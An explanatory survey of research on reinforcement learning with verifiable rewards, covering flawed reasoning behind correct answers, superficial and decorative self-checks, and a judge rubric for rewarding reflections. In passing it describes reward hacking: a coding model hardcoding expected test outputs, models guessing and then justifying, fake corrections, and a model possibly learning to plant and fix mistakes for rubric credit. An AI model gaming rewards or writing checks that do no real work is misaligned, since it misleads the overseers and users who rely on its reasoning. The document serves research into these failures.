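# Rewarding the quality of reasoning steps alongside correct answers in reinforcement learning

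## What does reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards reward, and what does it miss?

Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) trains language models by trial and error on tasks where a program can check the final answer. The model writes out its reasoning and an answer, the program marks the answer right or wrong, and the training algorithm makes responses like the successful ones more likely. *The Hidden Costs and Measurement Gaps of Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (Tu, Wu and colleagues, 2025) lists the usual checks as unit tests for programs, exact matches of numbers or text for mathematics, and comparison with retrieved documents for citations. Interest grew quickly after DeepSeek released its R1 model in 2025, and *Escaping the Verifier* (2025) describes RLVR as the standard way to get a model to reason at length.

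The reward depends only on the final answer. A correct answer gets the same reward whether the argument for it is good or bad, and whether or not the model does any checking after writing "let me double-check". Several research groups have therefore added a second reward for the quality of the reasoning, especially in passages where the model checks its own work. How much this second reward could add depends on how much the answer-only reward misses, which researchers disagree about.

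### One problem, four responses

Take the question "How many positive divisors does 36 have?" The answer is 9. The training algorithm treats the model as a *policy*, a rule that gives each possible output a probability, and samples several responses from it. Suppose it gets these four:

- A factorises 36 as 2² × 3², adds one to each exponent and multiplies: 3 × 3 = 9.
- B lists 1, 2, 3, 4, 6, 9, 12 and 18, leaves out 36 itself, and answers 8.
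- C adds the digits of 36 to get 3 + 6 = 9, adds the sentence "Let me double-check: yes, 9 is correct", and answers 9.
- D factorises correctly and states the right rule, but then adds 3 + 3 instead of multiplying, and answers 6.

The checker gives A and C a reward of 1, and B and D a reward of 0. Most RLVR work then uses Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which compares each response with the others in its group. The result of the comparison is the response's *advantage*:

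advantage = (reward − group mean) / group standard deviation

Here the mean and standard deviation are both 0.5, so A and C get an advantage of +1, and B and D get −1. The update makes responses with a positive advantage more likely and the rest less likely, within limits on how far one update can move the policy.

*Self-Aligned Reward* (2025) points out that every token (a word or piece of a word) in a response gets the same advantage. The digit trick in C is therefore rewarded as much as the factorisation in A, and the empty double-check is rewarded too. D's correct factorisation is penalised as much as the mistake at the end.

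The size of a response's advantage depends on the rewards of the other responses to the same problem. If C had been the only correct response, the mean would have been 0.25, the standard deviation about 0.43, and C's advantage about 1.73. A lucky answer to a hard problem can therefore get a larger advantage than a sound answer to an easy one. If all four responses had been correct, all four advantages would have been zero and the model would have learned nothing from the problem.

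The 1 or 0 in this example is an *outcome reward*, which depends only on whether the final answer is correct. A *process reward* depends on the quality of the steps, and might give D some credit for factorising and C none for adding digits. Reading the steps of millions of responses by hand is too expensive, so researchers often train a *process reward model* (PRM) to score each step. A PRM might give D's factorisation 0.95 and D's addition 0.1.

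A *reflection* is a passage in which a model re-examines, criticises or corrects its own earlier reasoning. B would have produced one if it had gone back over the list and found that 36 was missing. *Self-verification* is a model's judgement of whether its own solution is correct. C's "yes, 9 is correct" is a true self-verification, but nothing in the response supports it. *Reward hacking* means earning a high reward without doing what the reward was meant to encourage. A coding model does this when it writes a program that prints the outputs the tests expect instead of computing them.

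### Right answers from wrong reasoning

*Beyond Correctness* (Ye, Yu et al., 2025) gives a real case of the same kind as response C. In the problem, coins of 1, 2, 3 and 5 cruzeiros weigh 1, 2, 3 and 5 grams, except for one counterfeit that has the wrong weight. The task is to find the counterfeit on a balance scale in as few weighings as possible. The model's solution began by weighing the 1- and 2-gram coins against the 3- and 5-gram coins. These sides weigh 3 and 8 grams even when every coin is genuine, so the model's deductions from the scale tipping or balancing have no basis. (Weighing 2 and 3 against 5 would have been a sensible start, because genuine coins would balance.) Partway through, the model turned to code that was supposed to confirm the steps, then continued with the same plan. Its final answer of 2 weighings was correct, so it earned the full reward.

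Ye and colleagues put the problem into a short formula. Let α be the chance that the policy reasons validly, and let ε be the chance that invalid reasoning lands on the right answer anyway. Assume that valid reasoning always gets there. With a reward of 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, the expected reward is just the chance of being right, summed over the two cases:

expected reward = α × 1 + (1 − α) × ε = (1 − ε)α + ε

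Invalid reasoning contributes ε(1 − α) to the rate of correct responses. Dividing this by the total rate gives the share of correct responses that were reached through invalid reasoning.

| Chance of valid reasoning (α) | Chance that invalid reasoning succeeds (ε) | Expected reward | Share of correct responses with invalid reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 0.05 | 0.62 | 3% |
| 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.80 | 25% |
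| 0.2 | 0.05 | 0.24 | 17% |
| 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.60 | 67% |

The problem is therefore worst when the model is weak and the answer is easy to reach. Under this formula, a policy can earn more reward by raising α, which is what the trainer wants, or by raising ε, which means getting better at reaching answers without a valid argument. *The Policy Cliff* (2025) describes a low-effort way to raise ε, in which the model retrieves or guesses the answer first and then writes a plausible justification for it.

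Answers that are easy to guess are common in training data. According to *Spurious Advantage Hidden in GRPO* (2026), 55.95% of the problems in MATH-7.5K, a set of maths questions that looks open-ended, have short numeric or categorical answers. True-or-false questions are the extreme case. In *Learning to Generate Formally Verifiable Step-by-Step Logic Reasoning via Structured Formal Intermediaries*, Chen, Zhou and Zhang (2026) trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small open model from Alibaba, on true-or-false logic problems using GRPO and an outcome reward. On the hard problems, right answers rose from 46.0% to 91.31%, but responses with both a right answer and valid reasoning rose only from 9.0% to 21.97%, according to an LLM judge (a language model prompted to score another model's output against written criteria).

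If we take that last share as α, solving the formula for ε gives about 0.41 before training and 0.89 after. A coin toss would give 0.5, so the trained model did better than guessing, but in most cases its written steps did not validly lead to the answer. An overly strict judge would exaggerate the effect, but it would have to be very strict to account for all of it.

Ye and colleagues sampled 2,000 responses to ordinary mathematics problems from Qwen2.5-Math-7B, before any reinforcement learning, and had Anthropic's model Claude audit them. Claude found flawed reasoning in 26.28% of the correct responses. The audit prompt counts random guessing and skipped steps as flaws, along with logical and arithmetic errors, so some of these responses may be terse but acceptable. *FAPO* (Ding, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) used a different judge, Qwen3-32B, and found similar rates, between 20% and 40%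 of correct responses across three models. The flawed responses were concentrated on problems that the model rarely solved, which is consistent with the formula.

The outcome reward also errs in the other direction, as it did with response D. *Double-Rollout Reinforcement Learning with Sampling-based Reward Estimation* (2026) tests this by cutting a response off at 90% of its reasoning and having the model rewrite the ending. If the reasoning had determined the answer, the new endings should agree with the original. Some correct responses, particularly short ones, often led to wrong answers when the model rewrote the ending, which suggests that the original ending was a guess. A substantial fraction of the incorrect responses were on the right path, so training had been lowering the probability of good reasoning.

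All of this assumes that the checker judges answers correctly, which is often untrue in coding. *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (2026) cites an audit of two public training sets in which 25–28.5% of the audited tasks had tests that accepted at least one wrong program. Random checking errors tend to average out over training, but a weak test rewards the same wrong program every time.

Finally, a plain outcome reward usually gives "I don't know" the same score as a wrong answer, so guessing can't lower the model's score. On one set of factual questions, Tu and colleagues found that DeepSeek-V3 left 480 unanswered, while the reinforcement-trained DeepSeek-R1 left only 81. R1 was more accurate on the questions that both models attempted, but its accuracy was modest on those that only R1 attempted.

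### The case that outcome rewards already favour sound reasoning

None of this shows that outcome rewards fail to improve reasoning. Wen, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs*, argue that they do improve it, and their argument starts from much the same quantities. Valid reasoning reaches the right answer more often than invalid reasoning does. So in a large enough group its average advantage must be positive, and the average advantage of invalid reasoning must be negative. In the notation used above, with σ for the group's standard deviation, the averages are:

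valid reasoning: (1 − α)(1 − ε) / σ

invalid reasoning: −α(1 − ε) / σ

In the second row of the table, α is 0.6 and ε is 0.5, so the mean reward is 0.8 and σ is 0.4. Valid reasoning gets +0.5 on average. An invalid response gets the same +0.5 if its answer is correct, but −2 if the answer is wrong. These two outcomes are equally likely, so invalid reasoning gets −0.75 on average. Training therefore reinforces each invalid response that reaches a correct answer but discourages invalid reasoning overall, and Wen and colleagues conclude that α should rise steadily through training.

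This argument is good, but it depends on an assumption they call logical coherence, that correct reasoning is more likely than incorrect reasoning to produce a correct answer. They accept that the assumption can fail when a model has picked up a bias in earlier training that happens to give correct answers.

The argument also treats invalid reasoning as one class, but a *particular* bad habit gets a positive advantage whenever it succeeds more often than the group average. If a model gets a hard true-or-false question right 40% of the time, training will reinforce a habit that is right 50% of the time, however bad the logic. The argument also needs some responses in the group to be wrong. Once every response to a problem is correct, σ is zero, and training doesn't correct any flawed reasoning that remains.

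Their experiments address a dispute about whether RLVR teaches models anything new. The usual measure is Pass@K, the chance that at least one of K sampled responses is correct. Yue and colleagues reported in 2025 that models without RLVR overtake their trained versions on Pass@K once K is large enough. They took this to mean that RLVR makes a model quicker at finding solutions it could already reach. *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026), a survey, lists other findings that support this view, including one that reinforcement learning changes only 1–4% of tokens. It also lists opposing findings of Pass@K gains on tasks the model could not previously solve.

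Wen and colleagues think that many of the untrained model's late successes are lucky, and they propose a measure, CoT-Pass@K, that excludes them. It counts a response only if the final answer is correct and a judge also approves the chain of thought (the written reasoning). In the divisor example, Pass@2 is 5/6 because five of the six pairs of responses include A or C. CoT-Pass@2 is 1/2 because only three pairs include A, the one response that meets both conditions.

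They compared Qwen2.5-32B with DAPO-Qwen-32B, a version of the same model after RLVR. A small DeepSeek model judged each solution several times. On the 2024 and 2025 exams of the AIME, an American school mathematics competition, the base model caught up on Pass@K, as expected, but the trained model stayed ahead on CoT-Pass@K at every K up to 1,024. The 2025 result is stronger evidence because that exam came out after the base model's training data ended. They also checked some of the hardest cases by hand and confirmed that the base model often reached correct answers through flawed reasoning.

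The advantage was less clear on two easier sets, Math-500 and AMC23, and there was no improvement on Minerva, which has many physics problems. In their own repeat of the training, the average share of correct responses with approved reasoning rose steadily from the first steps. But after 180 steps, when the model was getting nearly all of the easier training questions right, a substantial fraction of its responses to them still contained flawed reasoning. This would be expected if the training signal disappears once the answers are all correct.

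Two other papers report similar findings. *Generalization of RLVR Using Causal Reasoning as a Testbed* (2025) finds that RLVR reduced derivation, copying and arithmetic errors in a 7-billion-parameter model, generally by more than training on worked examples did. In *Local Coherence or Global Validity?*, Samineni, Kalwar and colleagues (2025) report that a very small model wrote more error-free steps after RLVR on school arithmetic. This second result is weak evidence because their LLM judge agreed with human labels only 57.8% of the time, and they counted reasoning as coherent only when the answer was correct. The untrained model therefore scored zero by definition on every problem it had failed.

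### Replies to the CoT-Pass@K result

CoT-Pass@K depends on its judge to recognize flawed reasoning. Taşaltı, Hüdaverdi and Semedo (2026) tested this in *Does CoT-Pass@k Really Check the CoT?* by damaging 720 correct solutions in controlled ways. One edit changed a single number in the middle of the reasoning and left the final answer alone. The judge that Wen and colleagues had used approved 90% of the undamaged solutions and 92% of the ones with the changed number. Two larger judges also showed no meaningful drop in approval. Deleting the last quarter of the reasoning lowered approval by 3 to 8 percentage points.

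When only the final answer was changed to a wrong one, the two larger judges' approval rates fell to 18% and 34%. The rates were higher, at 25% and 54%, when the same wrong number also appeared throughout the reasoning. These judges seem to have mostly been checking whether the reasoning and the answer agreed. The original judge did not follow this pattern, and approved 71% of the solutions in which only the final answer had been changed.

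CoT-Pass@K also differs very little from Pass@K in newer models. With 64 samples per question, Taşaltı and colleagues report an average gap of 19.7 points for Qwen2.5 models and 4.1 points for the newer Qwen3.5 and Gemma 4 models.

The audit doesn't refute Wen and colleagues. The gap they measured on Qwen2.5 is reproducible, and a lenient reader could mistake one altered number in a long solution for a typo. But it is no longer certain that the judge rejected the untrained model's solutions because the reasoning was wrong. The judge may have been responding to how finished the solutions looked. The cases checked by hand are unaffected, but there are far fewer of them.

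Direct counts of flawed reasoning during training also conflict. Ye and colleagues found flaws in 26.28% of correct test responses before ordinary GRPO training and 8% after it, which seems to support the view that outcome rewards alone reduce flawed reasoning. Ding and colleagues trained the same base model, Qwen2.5-Math-7B, but found that the flawed share of correct responses stayed at around 30% while accuracy rose. The two groups used different judges and different problems, and either could explain the conflicting results.

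In *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning*, Yu, Tartaglini and colleagues (2026) measure whether the model uses its written reasoning at all, rather than asking a judge whether the steps are correct. They cut the reasoning off at successive points, make the model answer immediately, and record how far the probability of its eventual answer differs from what it is with the full text. If the answer is settled near the start, the rest of the reasoning made no difference to it. They also test whether another model, reading the reasoning with the stated answer removed, gives the same answer with and without the question. If it doesn't, the reasoning was too vague to stand alone.

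Researchers trained Qwen2.5-3B with outcome rewards on 40 puzzle and reasoning tasks. After training, the reasoning influenced the answer less on 19 tasks and was less self-sufficient on 17. Both measures rose reliably only on tasks where accuracy improved by more than 50 points. Consistent with this, *RLVR Sharpens the Pencil, Not the Mind* (2026) found that RLVR improved behaviour by changing the final output distribution, without reshaping the model's internal representations of arithmetic errors.

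Yu and colleagues then repeated the training without reasoning, so the model had to answer immediately. On tasks where both measures had ended up low, the model did about as well without reasoning, and slightly better on average. On the other tasks, reasoning raised accuracy by 18 points. The model was small and the tasks were mostly puzzles, so the proportions may not carry over to large models and harder mathematics. But when a model can get the answer without its written steps, an outcome reward does not train it to make those steps sound, including any steps that check its work.

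## What is a superficial check, and how common is it?

DeepSeek trained R1-Zero, the forerunner of R1, by reinforcement learning alone. During training, the model began to stop partway through a solution, reconsider and try again. DeepSeek called this an "aha moment", and within days several other groups reported the same behaviour in smaller models. Outcome rewards seemed to have taught the models to check their work.

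Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *There May Not be Aha Moment in R1-Zero-like Training*, found the same behaviour in models before any reinforcement learning. They gave 500 maths questions to several of these models and counted phrases like "recheck" and "let's try again". Every model family except Llama used them. In *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* (2025), the group reported that DeepSeek-V3-Base, the starting point for R1-Zero, used them too.

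Many of these reflections did not help. In responses from Qwen2.5-Math-7B, some reflections confirmed a correct answer and some corrected a wrong one, but others changed a correct answer to a wrong one or looped without reaching any answer. Liu and colleagues called these last two kinds *superficial self-reflection*. Qwen Pilot (2026), a team at Alibaba, later saw needless re-checks turn correct answers into wrong ones during reinforcement learning too, and named this the "Oops Moment".

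This definition depends on whether the response's final answer is correct. It doesn't count an empty "yes, that's right" after a correct answer as superficial, but it can count a careful check as superficial if the response goes wrong for some other reason. The group's main count, which found that most of the reflection phrases from a smaller Qwen model appeared in responses with wrong final answers, had the same weakness. The Effective Reflection Ratio later turned this kind of count into a score.

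### Three meanings

Later papers describe checks as "confirmatory", "self-affirming" or "decorative", and they do not all mean the same thing. Suppose that response A to the question about the divisors of 36, which correctly reached 9, had continued in one of these ways:

- **Assertion:** "Let me double-check. Yes, 36 has 9 divisors."
- **List:** "Let me double-check by listing them: 1, 2, 3, 4, 6, 9, 12, 18, 36. That makes 9." If the list had come to 8, the model would have gone back to look for the mistake.
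- **Pairs:** "Let me double-check with pairs: 1 × 36, 2 × 18, 3 × 12 and 4 × 9 give 8 divisors, and 6 × 6 adds one more. That makes 9." The model had already settled on 9 and would have given that answer whatever the pairs came to.

| Passage | Does the answer change? | Is there work that could reveal an error? | Would a different result change what the model does next? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assertion | No | No | No |
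| List | No | Yes | Yes |
| Pairs | No | Yes | No |

If "superficial" means the answer stays the same, all three passages are superficial. If it means the passage contains no work that could reveal an error, only the assertion is superficial. If it means the check doesn't influence the model, both the assertion and the pairs are superficial.

A *superficial check* is most usefully defined as a passage that is worded as a check but does nothing that could reveal an error. A reader can judge this from the text, and the verdict doesn't depend on whether the answer was already right. But most published figures measure whether the answer changed, because that is much easier to count.

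### How often the answer changes

*First Try Matters* (Kang, Deng and colleagues, 2025) studied eight reasoning models with 7 to 685 billion parameters. Each model wrote 3,427 responses to problems from five maths benchmarks: the 2024 and 2025 AIME exams, the AMC (an easier American competition), Olympiad Bench and Math500. Another language model marked every line in each response that gave an answer to the problem. Human annotators accepted 94% of a sample of 426 marked answers. A program then graded each answer as right or wrong.

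Kang and colleagues counted the text between one answer and the next as a reflection. They called a reflection *confirmatory* if a right answer stayed right or a wrong answer stayed the same, and *corrective* if a wrong answer became right. The remaining reflections replaced one wrong answer with another, or a right answer with a wrong one.

Over 90% of reflections were confirmatory, and for most models under 2% were corrective. The text after the first answer took up 16.8% to 47.8% of all tokens and raised accuracy by 1.4 to 3.5 percentage points. (The averages in the paper's appendix give a token range of 15.0% to 40.6%.) The models reflected more on easier problems. For example, Mistral's Magistral-Small stated an answer 9.3 times per response on the easier Math500 and 3.9 times on the 2024 AIME.

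This method misses any check that comes before the first answer. To include checks of intermediate results, Long, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Verification Dilemma*, used GPT-5 to label every step in responses from four models. Reflective steps often made up a third or more of all steps. In Qwen3-8B, 40–58% of reflective steps were rechecks of an earlier result, and the rest were mostly changes of approach. About 85–95% of rechecks were confirmatory. A human annotator labelled 1,000 reflective steps and found a similar rate, judging 54 of 482 rechecks to be corrective.

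### Why an unchanged answer is weak evidence

A rigorous check of a correct answer also leaves it unchanged, so it doesn't follow that nine checks in ten are superficial. Long and colleagues instructed GPT-5 to always label a check "unsuccessful" if it confirms an earlier result, so the list of 36's divisors would get that label.

Suppose a model with a perfect checker writes 100 responses and states an answer five times in each, which gives four reflections per response, or 400 in all. The first answer is right in 89 of the responses. The checker corrects the other 11 at the first opportunity, and every other reflection confirms an answer that is already right. Only 11 of the 400 reflections are therefore corrective, and more than 97% are confirmatory.

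These figures are close to those *First Try Matters* reports for DeepSeek-R1-0528, which got its first answer right 89.1% of the time and stated an answer between four and five times per response. We would therefore see a confirmatory rate above 90% from this model whether its checks were excellent or worthless.

The accuracy figures are better evidence. Reflection raised DeepSeek-R1-0528's accuracy from 89.1% to 90.6%, removing about 14% of its errors, net of any right answers it made wrong. It removed two-thirds of the errors on Math500 (95.2% to 98.4%) and about 4% on the 2024 AIME (89.6% to 90.0%). The Math500 figure may be too high, since an intermediate value wrongly extracted as a first answer would look like a corrected error. On the hardest problems, where a working check would be most valuable, reflection rarely corrected a wrong answer.

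Even this doesn't show that the checks were superficial. A model can carefully redo a calculation and repeat its mistake, especially if it misread the problem.

Tasks where most first attempts fail give a fairer test because there is plenty to correct. Weatherhead, Salim and Belbasis (2025), in *Illusions of reflection*, asked eight leading models of the time to invent trick questions of the kind psychologists use to test whether people think past an obvious wrong answer. Only 59 of 256 attempts were valid. The models then learned which items had failed, wrote a critique of each, and tried again. Of the retries that failed, 85.4% had the same kind of fault as before. Models that tried again without using a critique repeated the fault 88.8% of the time, so the critiques made little difference. LLM judges decided which attempts were valid, and they agreed only moderately with human coders.

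*When Should LLMs Trust Their Own Revisions?* (2026) reports an even starker case. OLMo-3-7B, an open model, got 533 of 1,319 school arithmetic problems right, and its revisions fixed no wrong answers and spoiled no right ones. A result this extreme may come from the set-up. Phi-4-reasoning-plus, a stronger model from Microsoft, fixed 27 answers and spoiled 31, although a tight token limit had cut off about half of its initial reasoning.

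### What models learn from reflective examples

Kang and colleagues investigated why models improve when they train on long, reflective responses, even though reflections correct so little. They collected responses in which the correct answer appeared more than six times, and cut them off after the first answer, the second, and so on up to the sixth, producing six training sets of 28 million tokens each. They then fine-tuned two small models on each set, training them to imitate the responses.

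With responses written by Qwen3-8B, the sets cut at the sixth answer gave 4.05 points more accuracy than the sets cut at the first. Better first answers accounted for 3.75 of those points and correction by later reflection for only 0.3, even though the models wrote about 5,600 more tokens of reflection per response. With responses written by DeepSeek-R1, better first answers accounted for 2.65 points and later correction for 1.15. Kang and colleagues suggest that reflections help by showing the model several ways to solve the same problem.

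They also tried to teach correction directly, by varying the share of training examples that contained a successful correction from 0% to 100%. The chance that a right answer would follow a wrong one stayed between about 4% and 6%, with no upward trend.

Reinforcement learning showed the same pattern. Kang and colleagues compared two models before and after RLVR. First-answer accuracy rose by 7.7 points in the 7-billion-parameter model and 4.6 points in the 32-billion one, but the contribution of reflection rose by only 0.1 and 0.3 points. The gains in these two models came almost entirely from better first attempts, whereas Liu and colleagues had expected outcome rewards to turn superficial reflection into effective reflection. Both models had already trained on long reflective responses, so the result could differ for a model that starts RLVR without that training.

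### What happens when researchers remove checks

Removing checks is another way to test their value. Liu, Shen and colleagues (2025) did this in *Efficient Reasoning Through Suppression of Self-Affirmation Reflections in Large Reasoning Models*, targeting reflections that only affirm what came before, usually after a correct step. They noticed that models tend to give a low probability to the "Wait" that opens these reflections. Blocking the word whenever its probability was low shortened the responses of five models by 8.4% to 18.7%, with almost no loss of accuracy.

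In one of their examples, a model affirms a wrong result. The question asks for the number of ways to put 3 maths books and 5 English books on a shelf if each subject must stay together. At one point the model computes 6 × 3! × 5! = 4,320 and adds "Yes, that's correct." The multiplication is correct, so repeating it could not have revealed the error. The first factor should be 2, because the two blocks of books can stand in only two orders, which makes the answer 2 × 3! × 5! = 1,440.

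Removing checks indiscriminately does more harm than removing them selectively. When Long and colleagues interrupted every recheck with an instruction to move on, average accuracy fell by 1.4 to 2.5 points in the three models they tested. They then interrupted a recheck only if more than 80% of the 30 most similar past ones had been unnecessary. Average accuracy rose by about half a point in two models and fell by 0.9 points in the third, changes small enough to be noise, while responses became 8–9% shorter. Many of the checks were therefore unnecessary, but some helped the models reach correct answers.

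Results from late 2026 are similar. In *DoubtLess* (2026), a method that steers a model away from unnecessary thinking shortened the reasoning of EXAONE-4.0 and Granite-4.2 without changing their accuracy on 70 competition problems. But *VERS* (2026) shows that stopping too early can lower accuracy. The researchers asked a model for its current answer after every paragraph, and treated the answer as settled once it had come up four times in a row. Returning the settled answer immediately gave 39.5% accuracy, 13.7 points lower than letting the model continue. When the model stopped thinking at the same point but could still write out a full solution, accuracy fell by only 3.9 points. So much of the benefit of continuing came from working through the problem once more, which the model could do in the solution itself.

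### Whether the model uses its own checks

The text of a check doesn't show whether the model relies on it. In *Reasoning Theater*, Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026) trained small classifiers called probes to predict a model's final answer from its internal activity. In 215 of 522 responses by DeepSeek-R1 to multiple-choice questions, the probe was at least 90% confident in one answer from start to finish. The model reconsidered, backtracked or had a sudden realisation in 2.0% of steps in those responses, compared with 4.5% in the others.

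Boppana and colleagues take this as a sign that such passages usually express real uncertainty. That seems right as a tendency, but the model still sometimes wrote as if it were in doubt when its internal answer never wavered. The timing of these passages was also not consistently linked to shifts in the probe's reading. The count covers changes of mind, not routine checks that find nothing wrong.

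A model can also write that it is correcting an error without actually correcting it. In *FoE*, Jiang, Dong and colleagues (2026) inserted hints that an earlier step was wrong into Qwen3-8B's reasoning. During its first solution, the model fixed the error 67.1% of the time. In later solutions, 64.2% of its responses were "fake corrections", which changed the wording but kept reasoning from the same error. In another 31.1%, the model refused to correct the error or ignored the hint.

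Zhao, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Can Aha Moments Be Fake?*, measured the influence of each step directly. They changed the numbers in a step slightly, made the model answer at once, and recorded how far the probability of its original answer moved. They did this once with the earlier steps intact and once with the numbers in those steps altered too. The score is the average of the two movements:

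score = ½ × (|change with earlier steps intact| + |change with earlier steps altered|)

If the probability moves by 0.02 in the first case and 0.10 in the second, the score is 0.06. Steps that score 0.005 or less are *decorative*. In a 2026 update covering newer models, nearly 60% of the steps that Qwen3.6-35B wrote on ordinary maths problems were decorative, as were about 35% for Kimi-K2.6 and nearly 30% for Nemotron3-Super-120B. Most of these steps were calculations, so the percentages don't measure how often checks are decorative.

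But some checks were decorative too, including some that contained real work. In one, the model simplified a trigonometric expression to cot x, then redid the whole simplification as a check. Changing the numbers in the check moved the model's confidence in cot x by less than one part in a hundred billion.

The measure probably exaggerates how much is decorative. The model has to answer immediately, so it has no chance to go back and correct the altered number, as a useful check would make it do. Zhao and colleagues found stronger evidence when they altered the earlier steps but left a correct check in place. Sometimes the model didn't use the check, followed the faulty steps and gave a wrong answer. By adjusting the model's internal activity while it processed the check, they got it to use the check and recover the right answer in up to about 51% of these cases. A grader reading the check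 would have had no reason to mark it down, because it was already correct.

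## What makes a reflection worth rewarding?

To reward good reflections, a trainer must first describe them precisely enough for a grader to recognise them. *Teaching Large Reasoning Models Effective Reflection* (Wang, Song and colleagues, 2026) gives one of the most explicit descriptions. In its method, Reinforcement Learning with Effective Reflection Rewards (RLERR), an LLM judge scores reflections against five principles, and this score is combined with an outcome reward.

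### The five principles

The principles run from the most basic to the most demanding:

1. *Truthfulness.* The reflection must judge the previous step correctly. It fails if it finds an error in a correct step or approves a wrong one.
2. *Constructiveness.* The reflection must propose a valid correction or a specific next step, as well as identifying the error. "This is wrong", with nothing after it, fails.
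3. *Specificity.* The reflection must pinpoint where the error is or what is wrong with the logic. "Calculation error in step 2" passes, but "the answer looks wrong" fails.
4. *Substantiveness.* The reflection must verify something rigorously, for example by deriving a formula again or checking the problem's constraints. A superficial check fails.
5. *Information gain.* The reflection must break a repetitive loop or open a line of reasoning that greatly reduces uncertainty. Restating earlier work fails.

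Wang and colleagues describe the lower principles as prerequisites for the higher ones, but this can't be strictly true when a reflection confirms a correct step. Such a reflection has no error to locate or correct, so it would fail on constructiveness and specificity and could never get credit for rigour. In practice, the judge's instructions set a fixed penalty only for untruthfulness.

### How the judge reaches a score

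The judge is a strong general model such as GPT-4o. It reads the question and the whole response, and looks for places where the model that wrote the response pauses to verify, criticise or correct itself, using phrases like "Wait" and "Let me double check" as clues. At each place, it works through the mathematics to check whether the previous step was correct. The prompt doesn't include the correct answer, so the judge has to rely on its own mathematics, which may not be good enough. Finally, it applies the five principles and returns the passages it found, a short analysis and a single score from 0 to 10.

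| Score | Label | What earns it |
|---|---|---|
| 0–2 | Harmful | Calling a correct step wrong, or a wrong step correct |
| 3–5 | Superficial | Repeating the same wrong logic, finding an error without fixing it, or expressing vague doubt |
| 6–8 | Effective correction | Finding a calculation or logic error and correcting it |
| 9–10 | Profound insight | Verifying the answer by a different method, breaking a loop, or finding a shortcut that greatly simplifies the problem |

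A reflection that fails on truthfulness can't score above 2, regardless of its length. This cap conflicts with the 3–5 band. If a model writes "let me check", repeats its wrong logic and concludes that nothing is wrong, it has approved a wrong step, so the cap applies. The 3–5 band would then cover only reflections that repeat the wrong logic without reaching a verdict, which is a subtle distinction for a judge.

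### Six reflections on one mistake

Suppose a model has to solve 3(x − 2) = 2x + 5 and writes:

- Step 1: 3x − 2 = 2x + 5
- Step 2: x − 2 = 5
- Step 3: x = 7

The only error is in step 1, where the 3 should also multiply the 2. The line should be 3x − 6 = 2x + 5, which gives x = 11. The table shows six possible reflections and the score the instructions imply for each. The last reflection is for a case where the model has already corrected the error.

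| Reflection | What the model writes | Score | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| False alarm | "Wait, step 2 is wrong. Subtracting 2x leaves 5x − 2 = 5." | 0–2 | Step 2 follows correctly from step 1 |
| False approval | "Let me double-check step 1. Yes, that expansion is right." | 0–2 | Step 1 is wrong |
| Vague doubt | "Hmm, 7 doesn't look right." The model keeps 7. | 3–5 | True, but neither specific nor constructive |
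| Error named but not fixed | "In step 1, the 3 should multiply the 2 as well." The model keeps 7. | 3–5 | True and specific, but not constructive |
| Error located and fixed | "In step 1, 3 × 2 is 6, so 3x − 6 = 2x + 5 and x = 11." | 6–8 | True, specific and constructive |
| Answer confirmed by a second method | "Put 11 into the original equation: 3 × 9 = 27, and 22 + 5 = 27." | 9–10 | A different method verifies the answer |

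This order is mostly sensible, because the two reflections that would mislead a reader get the lowest scores and the two that help get the highest. The top label overstates a substitution that children learn in school, but the substitution deserves a high score. If the model had tried it on 7, it would have got 15 on one side and 19 on the other, which would have revealed the mistake.

The instructions also handle some lucky answers well, provided the judge follows them closely. In the earlier question about the divisors of 36, response C added the digits to get 9 and then confirmed that 9 was correct. The answer is correct, but adding the digits is not a valid way to find it. The judge has to assess the previous step, so C should score 2 at most, but a judge that checked only the number would miss the error.

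### What a correct confirmation earns

Now suppose the model expands the bracket correctly and then checks it: "3 times x is 3x and 3 times 2 is 6, so 3x − 6 is right." The check is accurate and would have exposed a mistake. But none of the four bands describes it, because it does no harm, corrects nothing, and repeats the original method. Under the fourth principle, deriving a formula again counts as rigorous, while the 9–10 band requires a different method.

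The instructions describe a score of 3–5 as reflection that fails to add value, so a judge would probably give that score to a real check unless it used a second method. The superficial "yes, 11 is correct" would probably get the same score.

This conflicts with how Wang and colleagues define effective reflection, which includes confirming that correct reasoning is correct. Their showcase example is a confirmation. The trained model reaches the correct answer to a competition problem, 211, then rechecks a smaller case because 211 seems too large, and keeps its answer. The comparison model also reaches 211 but then changes its answer to 5. Keeping 211 was clearly the better outcome, but the 6–8 band doesn't cover confirming a correct answer, and the 9–10 band covers it only if rechecking a smaller case counts as a different method.

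Before reinforcement learning, Wang and colleagues fine-tuned their models on critiques the models had written themselves, and varied how many of these confirmed a correct solution. Adding 500 confirmations to 1,000 critiques that corrected an error raised average accuracy from 60.8% to 61.7%, but adding 1,000 gave 60.7%. These differences are too small and irregular to show how much a confirmation is worth.

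The instructions also don't give a score for a response with no reflection. If the judge gives it a 0, the model can score higher by adding a harmless check to every easy problem. Wang and colleagues acknowledge the related risk that a trained model may become too cautious and try to correct valid steps.

### Whether fixing a mistake pays better than avoiding it

If a routine confirmation scores 4 and a correction scores 7, a model can score higher by making a mistake and fixing it than by getting the step right. Suppose four responses all reach the correct answer, x = 11. Three make no mistakes and contain a routine confirmation, while the fourth makes the expansion error and fixes it. Using only the judge's scores, GRPO gives the fourth response an advantage of +1.73 and each of the others −0.58. Adding an outcome reward doesn't change these advantages, because all four responses receive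 the same reward. GRPO applies a response's advantage to every token in it, so training reinforces the mistaken step along with the correction.

However, making mistakes is risky. If a missed mistake scores 2, a model has to catch more than 40% of its mistakes to beat the routine 4. If a right answer is worth another 10 points, it has to catch more than 80%. A model could reach that rate with mistakes that are easy to spot, and it wouldn't need to plan this, since training reinforces whatever scores well. But a correct solution confirmed by a second method scores 9 or 10, so a model that learns to do this gains nothing by making mistakes.

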